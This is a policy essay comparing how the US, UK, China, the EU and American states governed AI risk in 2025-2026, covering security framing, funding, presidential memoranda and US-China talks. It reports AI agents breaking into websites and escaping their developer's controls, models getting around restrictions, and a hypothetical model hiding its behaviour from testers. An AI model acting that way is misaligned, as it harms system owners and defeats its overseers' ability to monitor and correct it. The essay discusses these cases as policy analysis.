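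Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, described the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and called for dismantling regulatory barriers (quoted in Klare 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). It also recommended that agencies test advanced models for national security risks and fund research on how to control them, but it gave developers no new safety duties.

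### What the new names changed

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The institute would stop working on bias and free speech and concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Its narrower remit still covered AI catastrophe, including loss of control of AI systems. That July it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

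The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, kept both "safety" and "security" out of the name, and complained that people had used regulation "under the guise of national security". He told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. Nobody can demonstrate a permanent loss of control in advance, as a laboratory can demonstrate that a model gives useful advice about a pathogen. One of the centre's first large public evaluations, in September 2025, found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek performed worse and were less secure than American ones. The centre also continued to test American models by agreement with their developers.

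The distinction between safety and security barely arises in China, because the word *anquan* means both. Officials can use it for a chemical leak, a spy or a runaway AI system, so readers have to work out from the measures which danger officials mean.

### Money for testing and money for weapons

| Programme | Purpose | Money |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Testing and standards | Up to $10 million |
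| Its renamed successor, 2026 | Testing and standards | About $10 million |
| British institute, 2025 | Testing and research | About £66 million a year |
| Pentagon contracts with four AI companies, 2025 | AI for military use | Up to $200 million each |
| Pentagon request for autonomous systems, 2026 | Mainly drones and uncrewed vessels | $13.4 billion |

The American centre's funding did not visibly increase after its name changed. Britain put £100 million into a temporary task force in 2023, and annual funding for the institute that succeeded it remained substantial after that institute was renamed. These cases are imperfect tests of the label's effect, but they provide little evidence that putting "security" in a title raises a testing budget.

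Military AI received far more money than AI testing. The Pentagon's request for autonomous systems was more than 1,300 times the American testing budget, though this overstates the contrast because most of the request would buy vehicles. The 2025 contracts are a closer comparison because they went to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for work with the same kind of models that the centre tests. The ceiling of one contract equals twenty years of the centre's budget. The British government promised more than £1 billion in 2025 for a "digital targeting web" connecting sensors and weapons, which equals about fifteen years of funding for its institute.

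These figures leave out some safety spending. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, does classified work on AI security, and the Energy Department tests models for nuclear dangers. Companies also pay for much of their own testing. A good test programme needs specialists and computing time but no military hardware, so a small fraction of the military budget could be enough. But ten million dollars would pay for perhaps forty experienced engineers at the salaries that leading AI companies offer. Security framing brought large sums into AI, but most of the traceable money went to using the technology.

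### The order Trump revoked and the memorandum he kept

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three days later, according to Klare, he told officials to terminate the measures Biden had adopted to regulate advanced models. But Biden's security memorandum remained in force until 5 June 2026, more than sixteen months into Trump's term.

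A president can issue either document alone and his successor can withdraw either alone, so the law does not explain their different fates. The security label may have helped the memorandum, but the order was also a much more visible target. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, while few voters had heard of the memorandum. Much of the memorandum also told agencies to use more AI, which the new administration wanted anyway. With only one document of each kind, it is impossible to tell how much the label contributed.

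Trump then replaced Biden's memorandum with his own, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). Its stated purpose is "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells the agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay.

Commentators disagreed about what the memorandum meant. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump was removing guardrails and giving only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare sees a more cautious policy, because the memorandum calls for rigorous testing and evaluation and Trump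 had issued an executive order on AI security three days earlier.

Klare's interpretation fits the order better than it fits the memorandum. Under the order, the NSA decides when a system is advanced enough to count as a "covered frontier model" and sets up a way for developers to submit such systems for government review before release. The review is voluntary, as it was under Biden. The memorandum's testing mainly covers systems that the government will use, and aims to ensure that they work and that enemies cannot tamper with them. These checks are useful, but a model could pass them and still be dangerous if someone else used it.

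Parts of the memorandum bear on catastrophe. Trump tells the agencies to prioritise research that makes AI reliable and controllable. He also gives security officials 120 days to set up partnerships with willing companies. These could include sharing threat intelligence, vetting staff and better protecting data centres. Such help would make model weights harder to steal.

Trump addressed the memorandum to fifteen officials and agencies, but not to the Commerce Department, which houses the civilian testing centre that Biden had given a central role in voluntary testing. The idea of government tests before release has outlasted a change of president, but a leading role in it has moved from a civilian office to an intelligence agency.

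### A company that tried to set limits

In February 2026, according to Klare, Anthropic insisted in contract negotiations with the Pentagon that the military should not use its Claude models to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI. He declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which largely bars a firm from federal contracts, and the company went to court.

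Hegseth's concern was reasonable. A military commander cannot rely on a system that a private company might withdraw mid-operation, and voters cannot remove the company's chief executive as they can a president. Still, the government used a security power meant for untrustworthy suppliers against a company that wanted more restrictions on its own product. Other developers could conclude that asking for limits may hurt their business.

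Trump's June memorandum made Hegseth's position general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If a developer discovered that a model in military use had been concealing its behaviour from testers, the developer would need official permission to switch it off, despite understanding the model best. The clause makes sense as protection against sabotage or a contract dispute, but it would delay the response to a loss of control unless the agencies could shut the system down themselves. The memorandum does require systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

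### Four events in autumn 2026

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 (Associated Press, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...*, 2026). The Council had first met on AI in July 2023, under Britain's presidency. A briefing by company heads raises the subject's standing but does not oblige any state to act.

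The agreement between the United States and China two days later went further. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, along with a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese government's text is almost identical but says "AI" instead (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump prefers "Super Intelligence", and according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use that term.

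The dialogue had already begun in trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. The Chinese Commerce Ministry's account, republished in Wallstreetcn's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*, lists AI seventh of ten subjects, after tariffs, coal and financial services and before direct flights. Vice-premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, lead the two sides, so the year's most promising step towards shared safety measures came through economic officials rather than defence or intelligence agencies.

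This arrangement has practical advantages, because trade negotiators meet often and are used to bargaining with a rival while competing with it. But it also ties the dialogue to disputes unrelated to safety. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI talks could stop too.

On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord promising to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The president called the accord "morally binding" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). Seven companies had made comparable promises to Biden in July 2023, including testing by outside experts. An auditor with real access would improve on those promises, but no one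 can sue or fine a company for breaking the accord.

Five days after the accord, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force under the intelligence director, Jay Clayton. Its first task, in Trump's words, is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and its second is to protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that the force answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff, and that its members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's research chief. It is not a regulator, and STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the force's review of how the government responds to incidents will look for improvements that need no new powers.

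Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, "The risk of not being first is high." He argued that being first would help the United States deal with the dangers on behalf of its people. This is a milder form of Aschenbrenner's case for a lead. His argument would be more convincing if he had said what the government would do with the lead, such as how long it would hold back a system its testers did not trust.

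### What the November meetings produced

Bessent had raised expectations on 10 November when he said the two sides expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

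Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* raises the question of which operations it covers.

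The understanding had a precedent in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included this in its published account of the meeting. The 2026 version covers far more decisions but is known only from one official's description. "Involved" is also a weak word, because it applies even to an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets drawn up by a computer. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

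The second round of the AI dialogue was a separate meeting. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report of 21 November, gave its date as 27 November. Public reports do not yet make clear what the meeting produced. Whatever the outcome, a dialogue needs several rounds to pass the test of persistence. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, but no second round followed.

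The incident channel also remains unfinished. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether the text defines an incident and who sits at each end. The AI channel has no published equivalent of the annex to the June 1963 hotline agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which specified the teleprinters and the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. The two countries agreed to that hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and it was working by the end of August.

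A channel between the two governments could still be valuable. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, describes a case in which AI agents from one country break into sensitive infrastructure in the other. It is unclear how the first government would convince the second that it had not ordered an attack. A channel might stop a war that began by mistake, though it would not prevent the break-in.

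The Federation of American Scientists uses a formula familiar to security planners, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence, so halving any one factor halves the risk. The channel would mainly reduce the consequence of an incident, while protecting model weights reduces the threat from thieves and testing reduces vulnerability. But the Federation's *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that threat and vulnerability become hard to separate when a system escapes control, because a flaw in human oversight turns the system itself into the threat. An agency that looks for hostile actors may therefore see no threat until the oversight has failed.

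Competition continued alongside the talks. Days before the summit, the United States restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres in other countries. Such centres had been expected to supply nearly a third of China's most advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to an estimate quoted in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The rule could lengthen the American lead and so make room for a delay, but the government has not committed to using the lead that way.

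Trump spoke both for and against regulating AI that week. At the Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, but added that "we have to watch it". In a Fox News interview after meeting Xi, he said that they both wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work out sensible rules together, according to UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. His administration has acted more consistently on his rejection of controls, and he has opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would benefit Chinese firms.

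### China's official measures

Chinese leaders have treated AI accidents as a matter for emergency planners as well as diplomats. The government's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, includes AI among the risks that officials should watch. That April, Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that AI brings unprecedented risks and called for early warning and emergency response systems. Amendments to the cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, add a general duty to strengthen monitoring of AI risks. In Shenzhen, Xi again said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

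These steps use security language without naming the United States as the danger, which counts in their favour on the test of direction. But there is little evidence of what they achieve. Listing a danger in an emergency plan doesn't show that anyone has rehearsed a response. Much of China's binding AI regulation also concerns political content. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the public have had to uphold "core socialist values", a rule that protects the party's authority, whatever it does for safety.

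### Rules from ordinary legislatures

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is instead a product law, adopted under the EU's power to regulate its single market, and it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The accompanying industry code lists loss of control among the risks developers must assess.

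Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate models, and require companies to restrict, withdraw or recall them. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No American measure under the security label gives officials comparable power over a developer without a government contract.

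American states have also legislated. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk to include a model evading its developer's control and killing more than fifty people or causing over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has taken the same approach with SB 315. Legislators justified these laws mainly on public safety grounds, as they do food and aircraft regulation.

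| Measure | Justification | Can it compel developers? | What has happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Safety, resting partly on a defence law | Yes, to report | Revoked after fifteen months |
| Biden's security memorandum, October 2024 | National security | No | Replaced after nineteen months |
| Trump's order on AI security, June 2026 | National security | No | In force |
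| White House accord, September 2026 | Leadership and self-policing | No | In force |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Product safety and the single market | Yes | In force, with some other duties postponed |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Public safety | Yes | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Legislation has weaknesses too. New York's fines are tiny beside the revenues of the largest AI companies, and a state cannot inspect a model that the Pentagon runs in secret. Legislators can also delay a law's requirements, as the EU did in 2026 when it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, until the end of 2027 or later. The Act's rules for general-purpose models remain in place, but the Commission has had the power to enforce them for only a few months and has not yet shown that it would order an American company to withdraw a leading model.

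How long a policy lasts probably depends more on its legal form than on its security label. A new president can cancel an executive order alone, but a legislature has to vote to repeal a law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and the Senate then removed it by 99 votes to 1. When Congress did not pass a replacement, Trump issued an order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He justified it partly by saying that the US needs to dominate AI and that this matters for national security, so the security argument was used against rules meant to reduce the danger from AI.

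This comparison favours legislation partly because the measures differ in more than their labels. An AI security act with inspections and fines could have the advantages of both kinds of measure. BioShield, the biodefence law, came close to that model. No such AI law exists yet, so it is uncertain whether the security label would help one pass Congress or mainly shift its contents towards beating China.

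### Whether the incidents did more than the framing

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, described earlier, was the first in a series. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal. According to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, concern in Washington "gained force" from these incidents. Perhaps governments acted because AI systems had broken into real computers, and would have acted however people had described AI.

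The timing supports this explanation up to a point. Trump's officials presented AI as a security contest from early 2025, and for more than a year that framing accompanied less oversight of developers. Then the government began asking for tests before release, proposed an incident channel with China and told a task force to study incident reporting. The security framing was there throughout, so it can't by itself explain why policy changed when it did.

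But the first change came five weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, when Trump signed the order on voluntary review on 2 June. Klare attributes the shift to evidence that advanced models had been getting around their restrictions, to the quarrel over who sets the rules for military AI, and to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding flaws in software that the company restricted access to it. On this account, the administration was moved by a demonstration of what the models could do, which a laboratory can provide without anyone suffering an attack. That is more encouraging for people who want governments to act before a disaster.

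Other pressures also contributed in the autumn. Voters who feared for their jobs were pressing legislators to slow AI, and Trump's party faced midterm elections in November, in which it lost seats. Heads of AI companies were publicly asking for a slower pace. The two presidents had also planned a series of summits and needed agreements to announce at them, and an AI hotline was an easy one to reach. These pressures overlapped with the incidents, so the separate effects are hard to estimate.

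Incidents cannot explain most of the binding rules, either. The EU adopted its Act in 2024, and California and New York passed their laws in 2025, before any AI agent was known to have carried out an attack like the one on Hugging Face. China revised its emergency plan in the same period. Those governments acted on forecasts, expert advice and smaller harms, through institutions that routinely regulate dangerous products. By contrast, the American federal government, which had rejected that kind of regulation, seems to have needed a shock before it would act.

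Security framing probably influenced the form of the American response more than its timing. After a run of accidents caused by American companies, a president might have chosen a safety regulator to lead the work, as governments do after an air crash. Trump chose the director of national intelligence and made staying ahead the top priority. The official explanation of the task force kept returning to adversaries, although the accidents involved no foreign enemy and OpenAI's agents had escaped the company's own controls.

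A better test would compare countries that faced the same incidents but described them differently. Australia would be useful to include because its government was a victim and it is not competing to build the most advanced models. If Australian officials responded with rules for developers while American officials responded with a task force on leadership, the difference would suggest that framing shapes what governments do once an incident has their attention. But the countries also differ in other ways, including that Australia has no leading developer to regulate at home.

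Attention also fades after an incident, as it did after earthquakes and the 2009 influenza pandemic. Clayton's task force has to report by 1 February 2027. If no AI agent breaks into an important system before then, the president will have less reason to act on the task force's recommendations. The RAISE Act will have been in effect for a month by that date, and it will require developers in New York to report incidents within 72 hours even if federal attention has faded.
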